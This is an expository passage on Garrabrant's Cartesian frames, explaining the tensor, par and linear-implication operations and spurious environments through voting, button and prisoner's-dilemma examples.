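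In the case of Jack and Kate, someone who can choose which voter to replace can ensure that Jack votes yes, or that Kate does, but can't ensure yy. Someone who has to be ready to replace either one can only rule out a single world of her choice from the four, for instance nn by planning to vote yes in either case. Jack and Kate acting together can bring about any of the four worlds.

Many organisations act through one representative at a time, and ⊕ suits a firm choosing which of two negotiators to send. As the envoys show, that choice can be a real power. But Garrabrant and colleagues want to use frames to help answer whether rational individuals can form an irrational group. Some philosophers count a group as rational when all its members succeed, which leaves the group with no actions of its own. Garrabrant and colleagues would instead judge the group as an agent, by the same standard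 as its members, such as whether it maximizes expected utility. For Jack and Kate, that requires a frame with a row where both vote yes. The sum has no such row. The product has a row that pairs a yes for Jack with a yes for Kate, but the agent only ever casts one of the two votes.

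## Tensor as two agents acting as a team

Unlike sum and product, tensor lets Jack and Kate both cast their votes. For C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), the formula that Barr found by working backward from duality is

C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D*)).

A column is thus a pair of functions, g from A to F and h from B to E, such that a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) for every a in A and b in B. This shared value is the column's entry in row (a, b). In *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the supervisor now overrides the mining robot and the drilling robot at the same time and directs them as a team.

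Barr's derivation explains why the columns must be morphisms for the algebra to work, but not why a team should face that environment. Garrabrant offers a reason, which he describes as very informal.

### Each teammate inside the other's environment

Alice is the agent of C, and Bob is the agent of D. The team decides what Alice does and what Bob does, so its options are the pairs in A × B.

From Alice's side, Bob is part of the environment, so each of her columns describes everything outside her, including what Bob is doing. If we fix everything outside the two of them, Alice's environment depends only on Bob's choice. Each b in B therefore determines one of her columns, which gives a function h from B to E. When the two form a team, Bob's choice becomes part of the agent, and h remains as the team's environment.

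We could also start from Bob and move Alice's choice into his environment, which gives a function g from A to F. Both descriptions are of the same team in the same surroundings, so they must lead to the same world for every pair of choices. The matching condition is therefore a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a), where the left side is the world in Alice's table and the right side is the world in Bob's. Each column of the tensor is one consistent way for Alice and Bob to be part of each other's environments.

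The formula also shows that if Alice's row a ensures S and Bob's row b ensures T, the team's row (a, b) ensures the worlds that S and T have in common. Every entry in row (a, b) is an entry of row a in Alice's table, so it lies in S. It is also an entry of row b in Bob's table, so it lies in T. For example, Jack can ensure {yy, yn} and Kate can ensure {yy, ny}, so together they can ensure {yy}.

### Three voters

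The worked example in Garrabrant's post adds a third voter, Luke. W now has eight worlds, from yyy to nnn, with the votes in the order Jack, Kate, Luke. Jack's frame is

| J₃ | Kate n, Luke n | Kate y, Luke n | Kate n, Luke y | Kate y, Luke y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack votes y | ynn | yyn | yny | yyy |
| Jack votes n | nnn | nyn | nny | nyy |

and Kate's is

| K₃ | Jack n, Luke n | Jack y, Luke n | Jack n, Luke y | Jack y, Luke y |
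|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate votes y | nyn | yyn | nyy | yyy |
| Kate votes n | nnn | ynn | nny | yny |

A column of J₃ ⊗ K₃ needs a function g from Jack's two votes to Kate's four columns and a function h from Kate's two votes to Jack's four columns. There are 16 functions of each kind, so there are 256 pairs.

Every world in the top row of Jack's table starts with y, so g must send Jack's yes to a column of Kate's table in which Jack votes yes. There are two such columns, and they differ only in Luke's vote.

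Suppose g sends Jack's yes to the column "Jack y, Luke n". Kate's table then gives yyn if she votes yes and ynn if she votes no. Jack's table must give the same two worlds, so h must send Kate's yes to "Kate y, Luke n" and her no to "Kate n, Luke n". If Jack votes no, his table now gives nyn or nnn, depending on Kate's vote. The only column of Kate's table with those entries is "Jack n, Luke n", so g must send Jack's no there.

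If g instead chooses the column where Luke votes yes, the same steps put a yes from Luke in every other place. Both pairs of functions pass the test for all four combinations of votes, and the other 254 fail:

| J₃ ⊗ K₃ | Luke n | Luke y |
|---|---|---|
| both vote y | yyn | yyy |
| only Jack votes y | ynn | yny |
| only Kate votes y | nyn | nyy |
| both vote n | nnn | nny |

This is Luke's own table transposed. It ought to be, because everything outside Luke is the team of Jack and Kate.

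The calculation generalizes beyond three voters. Let Z be the set of possible states of everything outside Alice and Bob, and suppose that Alice's choice, Bob's choice and the element of Z can all be read off from the world. Alice's columns are then pairs (b, z) and Bob's are pairs (a, z). By the matching condition, h(b) must be a column in which Bob does b, g(a) must be a column in which Alice does a, and the two must contain the same z. Since the z in h(b) can't vary with a and the z in g(a) can't vary with b, the same z appears for every a and b, provided that Alice and Bob each have at least one option. The tensor therefore has exactly one column for each element of Z, so the team's environment is Z, as it should be.

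The original election has only Jack and Kate, so Z has one element and J ⊗ K has a single column, with the entries yy, yn, ny and nn. This frame is ⊥, which describes the two of them as a single agent with full control.

### Assembling larger teams

Tensor has several properties we would want in an operation for building teams. C ⊗ D and D ⊗ C differ only in the order in which the members are listed. Adding a bystander, 1, to C changes nothing, because the columns of C ⊗ 1 are the morphisms from C to ⊥, and each of these corresponds to a column of C.

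Tensoring biextensionally equivalent frames also gives biextensionally equivalent teams, because duplicate rows and columns only add duplicates to the tensor. If two of Alice's columns have the same entries, replacing one with the other in h changes no outcome, so the tensor gains a duplicate column. If two of her rows a and a′ have the same entries, the matching condition forces g(a) and g(a′) to be columns with the same entries in Bob's table, and the team's rows (a, b) and (a′, b) agree everywhere.

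Associativity takes a little more work. Let Carol be the agent of a third frame X = (M, N, •). If Alice and Bob team up and Carol then joins them, the result is (C ⊗ D) ⊗ X. If Bob and Carol team up first and Alice then joins them, the result is C ⊗ (D ⊗ X). Both orders should produce the same team.

Garrabrant's proof compares each of them with a frame that treats the members equally. Its rows are triples (a, b, m), one option for each member. Its columns are triples of functions

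u from B × M to E,  v from A × M to F,  w from A × B to N,

which tell each member what environment she faces, given what the other two do. All three must agree on the outcome:

a · u(b, m) = b ⋆ v(a, m) = m • w(a, b)  for every a, b and m.

A column of (C ⊗ D) ⊗ X is a morphism from C ⊗ D to X*. One half of the morphism is a function w from A × B to N. The other half sends each of Carol's options m to a column of C ⊗ D, which is a pair of functions, one from A to F and one from B to E. Letting m vary turns these into functions of two arguments, v and u. The first equality holds because the pair of functions for each m is a column of C ⊗ D. The second is the matching condition for the morphism to X*. Every triple (u, v, w) that satisfies the equations arises in this way from exactly one column, so (C ⊗ D) ⊗ X is isomorphic to the symmetric frame. That frame does not depend on who joined first,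 so every other order of assembly leads to it as well.

With all three voters on the team, u must send each pair of votes by Kate and Luke to the column of Jack's table that records those votes, and v and w are determined in the same way. Only one triple (u, v, w) is possible, so the team has one column. It has eight rows and is ⊥ over the eight worlds.

The same description works for a team of any finite size, with one function per member.

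### Choosing a teammate

Tensor distributes over sum:

(C ⊕ D) ⊗ X ≅ (C ⊗ X) ⊕ (D ⊗ X).

Suppose a firm has two negotiators, C and D, and one lawyer, X. In (C ⊕ D) ⊗ X, somebody picks a negotiator, who then works with the lawyer. In (C ⊗ X) ⊕ (D ⊗ X), somebody picks one of two teams, each made up of a negotiator and the same lawyer. The rows match because a row of either is an option for one of the negotiators together with an option for the lawyer. The columns of (C ⊕ D) ⊗ X are morphisms from C ⊕ D to X*. Since ⊕ is the coproduct, each of these amounts to a morphism from C to X* and a morphism from D to X*, which are a column of C ⊗ X and a column of D ⊗ X. Those pairs are the columns of (C ⊗ X) ⊕ (D ⊗ X).

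Tensor does not distribute over product, as the weather example shows. Let U be the frame of someone who carries an umbrella or leaves it at home without knowing the weather, with two rows and two columns. Let R be the frame of a bystander on a rainy day, with a single row and the entries ur and nr, and let S be the bystander's frame on a sunny day, with the entries us and ns. R & S has one row containing all four worlds, so it is the unit 1, and (R & S) ⊗ U is U. But R ⊗ U has only the "rain" column and S ⊗ U has only the "sun" column, so their product is the table of four policies available to someone who looks out of the window before deciding.

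On one side the environment decides the weather and the umbrella's owner doesn't see it, while on the other the whole team sees it. The difference matters for any team in which only some members are informed. If Alice sees the weather before deciding about her umbrella and Bob must decide about his hat without seeing it, each row of their tensor pairs a policy for Alice with a single act for Bob. No row has Bob wear the hat exactly when it rains, so the team can't observe the weather in Garrabrant's sense, although Alice can. Tensor gives teammates joint control over what they do but no way to tell each other what they have seen. If Alice can signal to Bob, his table must already include the options for responding to her signal.

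### An agent can't be its own teammate

Suppose Alice can ensure some set S and Bob can prevent it. Then Alice has a row a with every entry inside S, and Bob has a row b with every entry outside S. In any column of C ⊗ D, the entry for (a, b) would have to appear in both row a and row b, which is impossible, so C ⊗ D has no columns. Without columns to distinguish them, all the rows count as duplicates, and the tensor reduces to ⊤, which has one row and no columns.

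Garrabrant concludes that tensor is for disjoint agents. If two people can each settle the same question, they can't both be free to settle it as they like, so a model that treats their choices as independent is inconsistent.

In the extreme case, an agent is teamed with itself, and C ⊗ C collapses to ⊤ if C controls anything. For instance, J₃ ⊗ J₃ would let one copy of Jack vote yes while the other votes no, though the world contains only one vote from him.

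A tensor can have no columns even when its agents don't overlap in what they control. In the number-matching table Q, a player guesses which of two boxes holds a prize. Let Q₃ be the same game with three boxes. Neither player can ensure a win or a loss, so neither can ensure anything that the other can prevent. A column of Q ⊗ Q₃ would need a function g from Q's boxes to Q₃'s and a function h from Q₃'s boxes to Q's, with a = h(b) exactly when b = g(a). For each of Q₃'s three boxes b, some box a in Q equals h(b), so b would have to equal g(a). But g has only two inputs and can't take three values, so Q ⊗ Q₃ has no columns.

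### Linear logic and the ban on copying

Garrabrant and colleagues note the deep connection between frames and linear logic but leave its usefulness an open question. Pratt had gone further in 1997, calling linear logic the natural logic of Chu spaces. The connection bears on whether agents can be copied. Linear logic has no general rule for getting C ⊗ C from C, because such a rule would let one coin buy both a tea and a cake. Jack's vote is limited in the same way, since he can cast it only once.

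The correspondence is less direct than it looks, however. The logic's operator ! marks formulas that we may both copy and discard. When C controls something, it can be copied but not discarded. A morphism from C to C ⊗ C exists because C ⊗ C has no columns, so the backward function has nothing to map. Discarding C requires a morphism from C to the unit 1, and for that C would need, for each world, a column in which that world results whatever the agent does. An agent facing such columns can ensure only that some world comes about, so an agent whose choices can be used any number of times, or not at all, controls nothing. The table !C from earlier has all these columns, because it has a column for every function from options to worlds.

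Copying in the useful sense means sending each option a to the pair (a, a), so that one decision sets both agents' options. With two outcomes, we can picture a column of C ⊗ C as one of Pratt's crosswords, a grid of 0s and 1s in which every row and every column is a column of C. The entries at the pairs (a, a) form the grid's diagonal, so copying works exactly when the diagonal of every crossword is also a column of C. It fails for Q. The grid with 1s at (1, 1) and (2, 2) and 0s elsewhere is a crossword for Q, but its diagonal has two 1s, and no column of Q does.

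*On Vaughan Pratt's crossword problem* (Bergman and Nielsen, 2015) studies the two-outcome tables that allow both copying and discarding. The easiest examples rank the options from best to worse and allow only the columns in which no option fails where a worse one succeeds. With two options, this gives the rows (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1).

Pratt had asked what happens if no option is better than another, in the sense that for any two options a and b some column has 1 for a and 0 for b. If there are finitely many options, every pattern of 0s and 1s must be a column. Suppose x and y are columns, and a grid has 1 in square (a, b) exactly when x has a 1 at a and y has a 1 at b. Each line of the grid is x, y or all zeros, so the grid is a crossword. Its diagonal must therefore be a column, and it has 1s exactly where x and y both do. A similar grid produces the column with 1s wherever x or y has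 one. For any option a, each other option has a column with 1 for a and 0 for that other option, and combining all of these by "and" gives a column with a single 1, at a. Combining such columns by "or" gives every other pattern except all zeros, which discarding already requires.

Pratt's result also covers countably many options. Bergman and Nielsen proved that it holds for any number of options if swapping 0 and 1 throughout a column always gives another column, but they constructed a counterexample to the general claim. So for an agent with a finite list of options, none better than another, free copying and discarding are possible only if its environment can produce every pattern of success and failure.

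### When the worlds record less

In the three-voter example, tensor gave the right team because each world lists all the votes. Suppose we only care whether the party happens, and that it happens if at least two people vote for it. Let p send each of the eight worlds to Y (party) or N (no party). Applying p to Jack's table gives

| | Kate n, Luke n | Kate y, Luke n | Kate n, Luke y | Kate y, Luke y |
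|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack votes y | N | Y | Y | Y |
| Jack votes n | N | N | N | Y |

The two middle columns are duplicates, and merging them leaves a frame with three columns, which we can call M:

| M | no party either way | the vote decides | party either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| votes y | N | Y | Y |
| votes n | N | N | Y |

Kate's table reduces to M as well.

There are now two ways to get a coarse description of the team. We can form the team from the detailed tables and then apply p, which gives

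| p(J₃ ⊗ K₃) | Luke n | Luke y |
|---|---|---|
| both vote y | Y | Y |
| only Jack votes y | N | Y |
| only Kate votes y | N | Y |
| both vote n | N | N |

Or we can apply p first and then form the tensor M ⊗ M. Each line of the resulting two-by-two grid must read NN, YN or YY, with the yes vote first, so a yes vote never prevents a party that a no vote would have allowed. There are six such grids:

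| M ⊗ M | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both vote y | N | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| only Jack votes y | N | N | N | Y | Y | Y |
| only Kate votes y | N | N | Y | N | Y | Y |
| both vote n | N | N | N | N | N | Y |

Replacing N with 0 and Y with 1 gives Pratt's table of trains and stations. Columns 2 and 5 are the true team's, and the other four have no counterpart in the election.

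Jack and Kate are a majority, so together they control whether the party happens, as the table with two columns shows. But in M ⊗ M every row contains both an N and a Y, which would mean that two voters out of three can't ensure either outcome.

For sum and product, it makes no difference whether we apply p before or after the operation, because their tables only copy entries from the original tables. Tensor, however, requires a pair of functions to give equal entries. Entries that differ in the detailed worlds can become equal in the coarser ones, so pairs that failed this test before applying p may pass it afterward.

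If a · h(b) and b ⋆ g(a) are the same world, they are still the same after we apply p, so every column of the true team remains. The only possible error is that the tensor of the coarse frames has extra columns, which can take away some of the team's guarantees but can't add any.

### The coin and the dictator

Garrabrant changes the voting rule to show what information M lacks. Jack, Kate and Luke vote as before, and then somebody tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the majority wins. If it lands tails, one of the three is picked at random, and that person's vote decides whether the party happens.

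Jack's table under this rule is M again, once we merge duplicates. There is no party, however Jack votes, if the coin lands heads and the others both voted against, or if Kate or Luke is dictator and voted against. His vote decides the outcome if he is dictator, or if the coin lands heads and the others are split. In the remaining cases, there is a party however he votes. The same goes for Kate.

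This time all six columns of M ⊗ M describe something that could happen:

| Column | What happens outside the team |
|---|---|
| 1 | Luke is dictator and votes against |
| 2 | the majority rules and Luke votes against |
| 3 | Kate is dictator |
| 4 | Jack is dictator |
| 5 | the majority rules and Luke votes for |
| 6 | Luke is dictator and votes for |

So M ⊗ M is the correct team under the coin rule, where Jack and Kate can't guarantee a party because Luke may become dictator, but it is the wrong team under simple majority rule. Jack and Kate each have the frame M in both elections, yet the teams differ. Any operation that computes the team from these two frames alone must give the same answer for both elections, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

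M omits how each voter's choice appears in the other's columns. Under majority rule, if Kate votes yes, Jack can't be in the column where there is no party either way, because his own yes would complete a majority. Without this constraint, h can send Kate's yes to that column. The button frame has the same defect. P ⊗ P includes a column in which the Earth is lost whatever the two players do, as if a third person also had a button.

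Coarse worlds also hide overlaps between agents. Jack and Kate have the same coarse frame, M, so M ⊗ M is also the tensor of Jack's coarse frame with itself. In the detailed worlds, the tensor of Jack's frame with itself collapsed because Jack controls his own vote. In the coarse worlds he controls nothing, since his vote alone never settles whether there is a party, so the tensor is an ordinary-looking table with six columns, even though Jack can't form a team with himself.

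One response is to keep the worlds detailed until the team has been formed, but this requires knowing the details. Garrabrant also lets the modeller delete columns that don't fit the situation, using knowledge that isn't in either agent's table.

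## Par and linear implication as combined agents

Tensor puts two agents on one side of the table and leaves everything else on the other. Par starts with the environments, combining them as tensor combines agents, and whatever remains is the new agent. For C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆),

C ⅋ D = (hom(C*, D), E × F).

A column is a pair (e, f), with one environment from each frame. A row is a morphism from C* to D, which consists of a function g from E to B and a function h from F to A such that

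h(f) · e = g(e) ⋆ f  for every e in E and f in F.

This shared world is the entry. If Alice is the agent of C and Bob is the agent of D, then h gives Alice an option for each environment Bob might face, and g gives Bob an option for each environment Alice might face. For every pair of environments, the two rules must lead to the same world in both tables. Player linked the two boards of Q ⅋ Q in the same way.

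Since C ⅋ D = (C* ⊗ D*)*, we can also compute par by transposing both tables, taking their tensor, and transposing the result.

### Three small cases

In P ⅋ P, an agent plays the button game against two separate opponents. There are four functions of each kind, so 16 pairs of rules, and two of them satisfy the condition:

| P ⅋ P | both opponents press | only the first presses | only the second presses | neither presses |
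|---|---|---|---|---|
| in each game, copy the other game's opponent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| press in both games | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combined agent cannot refrain in both games, because if only the first opponent pressed, the Earth would be destroyed in the first game and survive in the second, and the two games must end the same way. The first three columns are duplicates, and merging them gives P again. So the combined agent has the same powers as one player, who can ensure that the Earth is destroyed but not that it survives.

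In the election with only Jack and Kate, a column of J ⅋ K contains Kate's vote, from Jack's table, and Jack's vote, from Kate's table. Since every world records both votes, the rules have to reproduce the votes in the column, and only one row is possible:

| J ⅋ K | both vote y | only Jack votes y | only Kate votes y | both vote n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vote as the column says | yy | yn | ny | nn |

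The par of Jack's and Kate's frames is 1, the frame of a powerless bystander. Jack and Kate are each other's environments, so combining their environments puts both of them in the columns and leaves nobody to be the agent. The tensor of the two frames is ⊥, the frame of an agent that controls everything.

When Luke is added, J₃ ⅋ K₃ has 4 × 4 = 16 columns and 256 candidate rows, but none of the candidates works. Each entry in a row must be a world that appears in both a column of Jack's table and a column of Kate's, and there is no such world when Luke votes yes in Jack's column and no in Kate's. With no rows to tell them apart, the 16 columns merge into one, leaving 0, the frame of an agent with no options.

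### Par as overlap

Par gives a more informative result when the agents are larger. Let JK be the frame whose agent is Jack and Kate and whose environment is Luke, and let KL be the frame whose agent is Kate and Luke and whose environment is Jack. Each column of JK ⅋ KL specifies Luke's vote and Jack's vote. Each row is a pair of rules. The first sets Jack's and Kate's votes based on Jack's vote in the column, and the second sets Kate's and Luke's votes based on Luke's. Both rules must produce the same world in every column, so the first must copy Jack's vote, the second must copy Luke's, and both must always give Kate the same vote. Only Kate's vote is left free, so JK ⅋ KL is Kate's own frame, K₃.

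If the worlds list everyone's choices, transposing the frame of any group of people gives the frame of everyone outside the group. Tensor joins two groups with no members in common. Par therefore takes the people outside each group, joins them, and then takes everyone else. By De Morgan's law for sets, this leaves the members that the two groups share.

The two sets of outsiders must not overlap, so the original groups must together include everyone. In the two-person election, the one-person groups of Jack and Kate together include everyone but share no members, so the result is a bystander. In the three-person election, they leave out Luke, so par collapses.

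*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes this requirement as each agent being large enough for the other's environment to fit inside it. Garrabrant notes that par is trivial if any fact about the world is determined outside both agents. This is the transpose of the rule about disjoint teammates: if some column of C lies entirely inside a set S and some column of D lies entirely outside S, then C ⅋ D has no rows.

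Par can also be trivial when nothing outside the two agents settles any fact. Under majority rule, Jack and Kate together decide whether the party happens. But if the worlds record only whether the party happens, each of them has the frame M, which has one column with no party however the agent votes and another with a party however the agent votes. M ⅋ M therefore has no rows. One of its columns combines an environment in which Kate and Luke both voted no with one in which Jack and Luke both voted yes, although the two cannot occur in the same election. For the number-matching games Q and Q₃, Q ⅋ Q₃ has no rows for a different reason. No column of either game settles anything, but each table is its own transpose and Q ⊗ Q₃ has no columns.

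Garrabrant included par for completeness and did not expect to use it very often. Simple examples usually involve small agents in a large environment. A driver and a cyclist are an easy example of two agents that don't overlap, but they don't control the weather, and it is hard to think of two agents that together control everything.

Even when par is not trivial, it gives the combined agent little power. Suppose both frames have at least one column and every entry in row (g, h) of C ⅋ D lies in S. Choose any e in E. The entries in Bob's row g(e) are the values g(e) ⋆ f, which all lie in S, so Bob could have ensured S alone. By the same argument, so could Alice. A team, however, can ensure outcomes that neither member could ensure alone, as when Jack and Kate ensure yy.

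### Can a team become a par agent?

A morphism from C ⊗ D to C ⅋ D would turn a team into a par agent. The obvious way to define one is to send each pair of options (a, b) to the fixed rules "Alice does a" and "Bob does b", which ignore the environments. But these rules form a row of C ⅋ D only if

a · e = b ⋆ f  for every e in E and f in F.

Every entry in both rows would then have to be the same world, so this works only when the two agents' options both guarantee that world.

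For tables with two worlds, there isn't always a less obvious morphism either. If there were, taking C to be ⊥ and D to be 1 would give a morphism from ⊥ to 1, and MIX fails for these tables because no such morphism exists.

For any W, there is only one candidate: g sends every row w of ⊥ to the single row of 1, and h sends every column v of 1 to the single column of ⊥. The matching condition is then

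w = v  for every w and v in W.

This is true only if W has at most one world. If W has exactly one world, every entry in every table is the same, so the fixed rules always work, but nobody's choices make any difference.

A second example fails for a different reason. The columns of ⊥ ⊗ ⊥ are morphisms from ⊥ to ⊥*, which is 1, so if W has two or more worlds there are no columns. But ⊥ ⅋ ⊥ is isomorphic to ⊥ and has one column. A morphism from ⊥ ⊗ ⊥ to ⊥ ⅋ ⊥ would have to send that column back to a column of ⊥ ⊗ ⊥, so there is no morphism. In terms of groups, ⊥ is everyone, and everyone can't form a team (⊗) with a second copy of everyone, although the overlap (⅋) of the two copies is still everyone.

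Some pairs of frames still have such a morphism. P ⊗ P and P ⅋ P are both biextensionally equivalent to P, so morphisms exist between them in both directions. However, if only the two players have buttons, P ⊗ P isn't the real team. The real team's table has one column, and its agent can ensure that the Earth survives. The agent of P ⅋ P can't ensure this, so there is no morphism from the real team to P ⅋ P.

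### A team with a missing player

Linear implication has a more natural interpretation:

C ⊸ D = (hom(C, D), A × F).

Garrabrant reads this frame as "D with a C-shaped hole in it". His example is a football team, D, that has lost one of its players, C. The player is now part of the team's environment, which has to supply both the conditions the team faces, f, and the player's choice, a. The options are morphisms from C to D because each one is an interface through which C's agent can take the place of D's agent.

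We can test this on the voters by removing Jack from his team with Kate. A row of J₃ ⊸ JK is a morphism from J₃ to JK. Its forward function maps Jack's vote to a pair of votes by Jack and Kate, and its backward function maps Luke's vote to a pair of votes by Kate and Luke. Each function must keep its input vote unchanged, and both must add the same fixed vote for Kate. There are two such morphisms, one for each way Kate can vote. The columns are the four combinations of votes by Jack and Luke, so J₃ ⊸ JK is Kate's frame, as expected.

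L₃ ⊸ JK has no rows because there is no morphism from L₃ to JK. Luke can ensure his own yes, and morphisms preserve guarantees, so such a morphism would let the team of Jack and Kate ensure a yes from Luke. They can't ensure this because Luke is not on their team.

Both results follow from par, because C ⊸ D is isomorphic to C* ⅋ D. For groups, C* is everyone outside C, so C* ⅋ D is the overlap between C* and D, or the members of D who are not in C. Par requires that C* and D together include everyone, so C must be part of D.

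Two extreme cases also fit this reading:

1 ⊸ C ≅ C  and  C ⊸ ⊥ ≅ C*.

A morphism from 1 to C picks a row of C, and each column of 1 ⊸ C pairs the bystander's only row with a column of C, so 1 ⊸ C has the same entries as C. Removing a bystander from an agent therefore changes nothing. The second identity, C ⊸ ⊥ ≅ C*, is Barr's result about the dualizing object. It also makes sense for agents, because removing C from the agent that controls everything leaves everything outside C. Garrabrant notes that we could define C* as C ⊸ ⊥.

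### Chaining and filling holes

Let X = (M, N, •) be a third frame. As a reader observed in the comments on *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, there is always a morphism

(C ⊸ D) ⊗ (D ⊸ X) → C ⊸ X.

An option on the left is a morphism (g₀, h₀) from C to D together with a morphism (g₁, h₁) from D to X. The forward function composes them into a morphism from C to X, which is an option on the right.

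The backward function must send each column (a, n) of C ⊸ X, where a is an option of C and n is an environment of X, to a column of the tensor. That column specifies the environment each teammate faces, given the other's choice. If the second teammate chooses (g₁, h₁), the first faces (a, h₁(n)). If the first chooses (g₀, h₀), the second faces (g₀(a), n). The resulting world is g₀(a) ⋆ h₁(n) in the first teammate's table and g₁(g₀(a)) • n in the second's. These are equal because (g₁, h₁) is a morphism from D to X. The second expression is also the entry for the composite morphism in column (a, n) of C ⊸ X, so the matching condition holds.

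Suppose C is J₃, D is JK and X is ⊥. On the left, J₃ ⊸ JK is Kate and JK ⊸ ⊥ is Luke, so their tensor is the team of Kate and Luke. On the right, J₃ ⊸ ⊥ is everyone except Jack, which is the same team, so nothing is lost. But the morphism often can't be reversed. Suppose instead that C and X are both 1 and D is J₃, Jack's frame. Then 1 ⊸ 1 has a row, because a bystander can stand in for a bystander. J₃ ⊸ 1 has no rows, because Jack can ensure things that a bystander can't and so can't stand in for one. Any tensor that includes J₃ ⊸ 1 therefore has no rows either.

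Replacing C by 1, D by C and X by D in the general morphism gives

C ⊗ (C ⊸ D) → D,

because 1 ⊸ C is C and 1 ⊸ D is D. This morphism fills the hole. The missing player chooses a, the rest of the team chooses an interface (g, h), and the result is the option g(a) of the complete team.

### Modelling roles

Another reader of the post wanted to use ⊸ to model roles in organisations, hoping to learn something about how organisations solve coordination problems. A role here is a place in a process that any compatible agent can fill. But the operation produced only an agent-shaped hole in a specific frame, and the reader couldn't find a way to abstract the role itself. Attempts to compose roles also all seemed to end in contradictions, in the form of "null", the frame with no rows and no columns.

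The first difficulty comes from the definition, which requires both the agent C and the frame D. One way to loosen it is to treat C as a job description. If a candidate's frame Y has a morphism to C, the candidate can act through C, and combining this morphism with the one that fills the hole gives

Y ⊗ (C ⊸ D) → C ⊗ (C ⊸ D) → D.

Any agent with a morphism to C can fill a C-shaped hole. But if the worlds name people, this requirement excludes obvious substitutes. For example, Luke can't take Jack's place on a committee, because there is no morphism from L₃ to J₃. To allow the substitution, the worlds would have to record how each seat votes but not who occupies it.

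Recording only seats can itself lead to a contradiction. Two candidates for the same seat now have the same frame, and each controls the seat's vote. Their tensor treats them as if both could occupy the seat and vote differently, so it has no columns. The result is ⊤, not null. None of the five operations produces null unless one of the original frames is already null, so the reader may have been using "null" loosely.

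Candidates for one role are alternatives, which suggests combining them with a sum. For candidates Y and Z,

(Y ⊕ Z) ⊸ D ≅ (Y ⊸ D) & (Z ⊸ D).

The rows agree because a morphism from Y ⊕ Z to D is a pair of morphisms, one from Y and one from Z. The columns agree because each one pairs an option of Y or Z with an environment of D. The rest of the team therefore needs an interface for each candidate, and the environment determines which candidate arrives. This gives a hole that more than one agent can fill, but the modeller still has to list the candidates and specify D. If any candidate has no morphism to D, the frame has no rows.

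## Removing impossible environments from sums and teams

Sum and tensor compute a new table using only the information in two old ones. Garrabrant pointed out that both can therefore include environments that the situation rules out. He calls these environments spurious and lets the modeller delete them, under a condition that prevents her from deleting too many.

### Alice before and after a commitment

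His example for the sum is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Let the worlds be Alice's payoffs, from 0 to 3. Her frame is

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Alice defects | 3 | 1 |

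If Alice commits to cooperating, her frame shrinks to C₁, which has the single row (2, 0). If she commits to defecting, it shrinks to C₂, with the row (3, 1). Someone who can still choose between the two commitments is just Alice before she has made either, so we might expect C₁ ⊕ C₂ to be her original table. But a column of a sum contains one response for each frame, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 columns:

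| C₁ ⊕ C₂ | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Alice defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the last two columns, Bob's move depends on Alice's, so he would have to see her move before making his own. The table is correct if he can see it, but in the ordinary dilemma he can't, so those two columns are spurious.

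The extra columns undermine the usual argument for defecting. In every column of her original table, Alice gets one more by defecting than by cooperating. But in the extra column where Bob copies her, she gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting.

More detailed worlds would not solve the problem, because the four payoffs already identify the four combinations of moves. A sum pairs every column of one frame with every column of the other without comparing their entries, so adding detail to the entries cannot exclude a pair.

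### A third button

In the button game, the tensor has the spurious column. Pressing guarantees 0 from either seat, so every column of P ⊗ P must have 0 in the three rows where somebody presses. In the last row, both 1 and 0 satisfy the matching condition:

| P ⊗ P | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| both press | 0 | 0 |
| only the first presses | 0 | 0 |
| only the second presses | 0 | 0 |
| neither presses | 1 | 0 |

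Column 1 alone is the correct table for the two players as a single agent. Column 2 comes from the functions g and h that send both options, even "refrain", to the column "other presses". These functions are allowed because the matching condition depends only on entries, not labels. A column of zeros is consistent with a second player who refrains, provided that something else destroys the Earth.

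If a third player also has a button, column 2 is the case where he presses it, and P ⊗ P correctly models the team. If there are only two buttons, including column 2 takes away the team's most important power, which is to ensure that the Earth survives. The players can do this with column 1 alone by both refraining, but no row guarantees survival once column 2 is included.

Here, unlike in the dilemma, more detail would help. If the worlds recorded what each player did, the tensor would have only one column.

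### Sub-sums and sub-tensors

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A sub-sum of C and D is a frame

(A ⊔ B, X, ⋄), where X is a subset of E × F,

with the same entries as C ⊕ D in the columns that remain, such that

C ≃ (A, X, ⋄)  and  D ≃ (B, X, ⋄).

In a sub-sum of C and D, the rows that came from C must form C, apart from duplicates, and likewise for D. We write C ⊞ D for the set of all sub-sums of C and D.

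A sub-tensor of C and D is a frame

(A × B, X, •), where X is a subset of hom(C, D*),

with the same entries as C ⊗ D in the remaining columns, such that

C ≃ (A, B × X, •₁)  and  D ≃ (B, A × X, •₂),

where a •₁ (b, x) and b •₂ (a, x) both equal (a, b) • x. The set of all sub-tensors is C ⊠ D.

The conditions on a sub-tensor reverse the step that formed the team. If Alice is the agent of C and Bob is the agent of D, the first condition moves Bob's choice b out of the team and back into Alice's environment, next to whatever x describes. The resulting table must match C, apart from duplicates. The second condition does the same for Bob and D.

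For finite tables, both definitions require every distinct column of C and of D to appear at least once in the recovered tables. This limits how many columns the modeller can delete but never forces her to delete any.

### Which deletions qualify

The four columns of C₁ ⊕ C₂ have 16 subsets. A subset gives a sub-sum if the top row still contains both 2 and 0 and the bottom row still contains both 3 and 1. Seven subsets pass:

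| Columns kept | A situation that fits |
|---|---|
| cooperates, defects | Bob can't see Alice's move |
| copies, opposite | Bob sees her move and decides only whether to match it |
| cooperates, defects, copies | Bob can fix his move in advance or promise to match hers |
| cooperates, defects, opposite | Bob can fix his move in advance or promise to do the opposite |
| cooperates, copies, opposite | Bob sees her move but can't defect unconditionally |
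| defects, copies, opposite | Bob sees her move but can't cooperate unconditionally |
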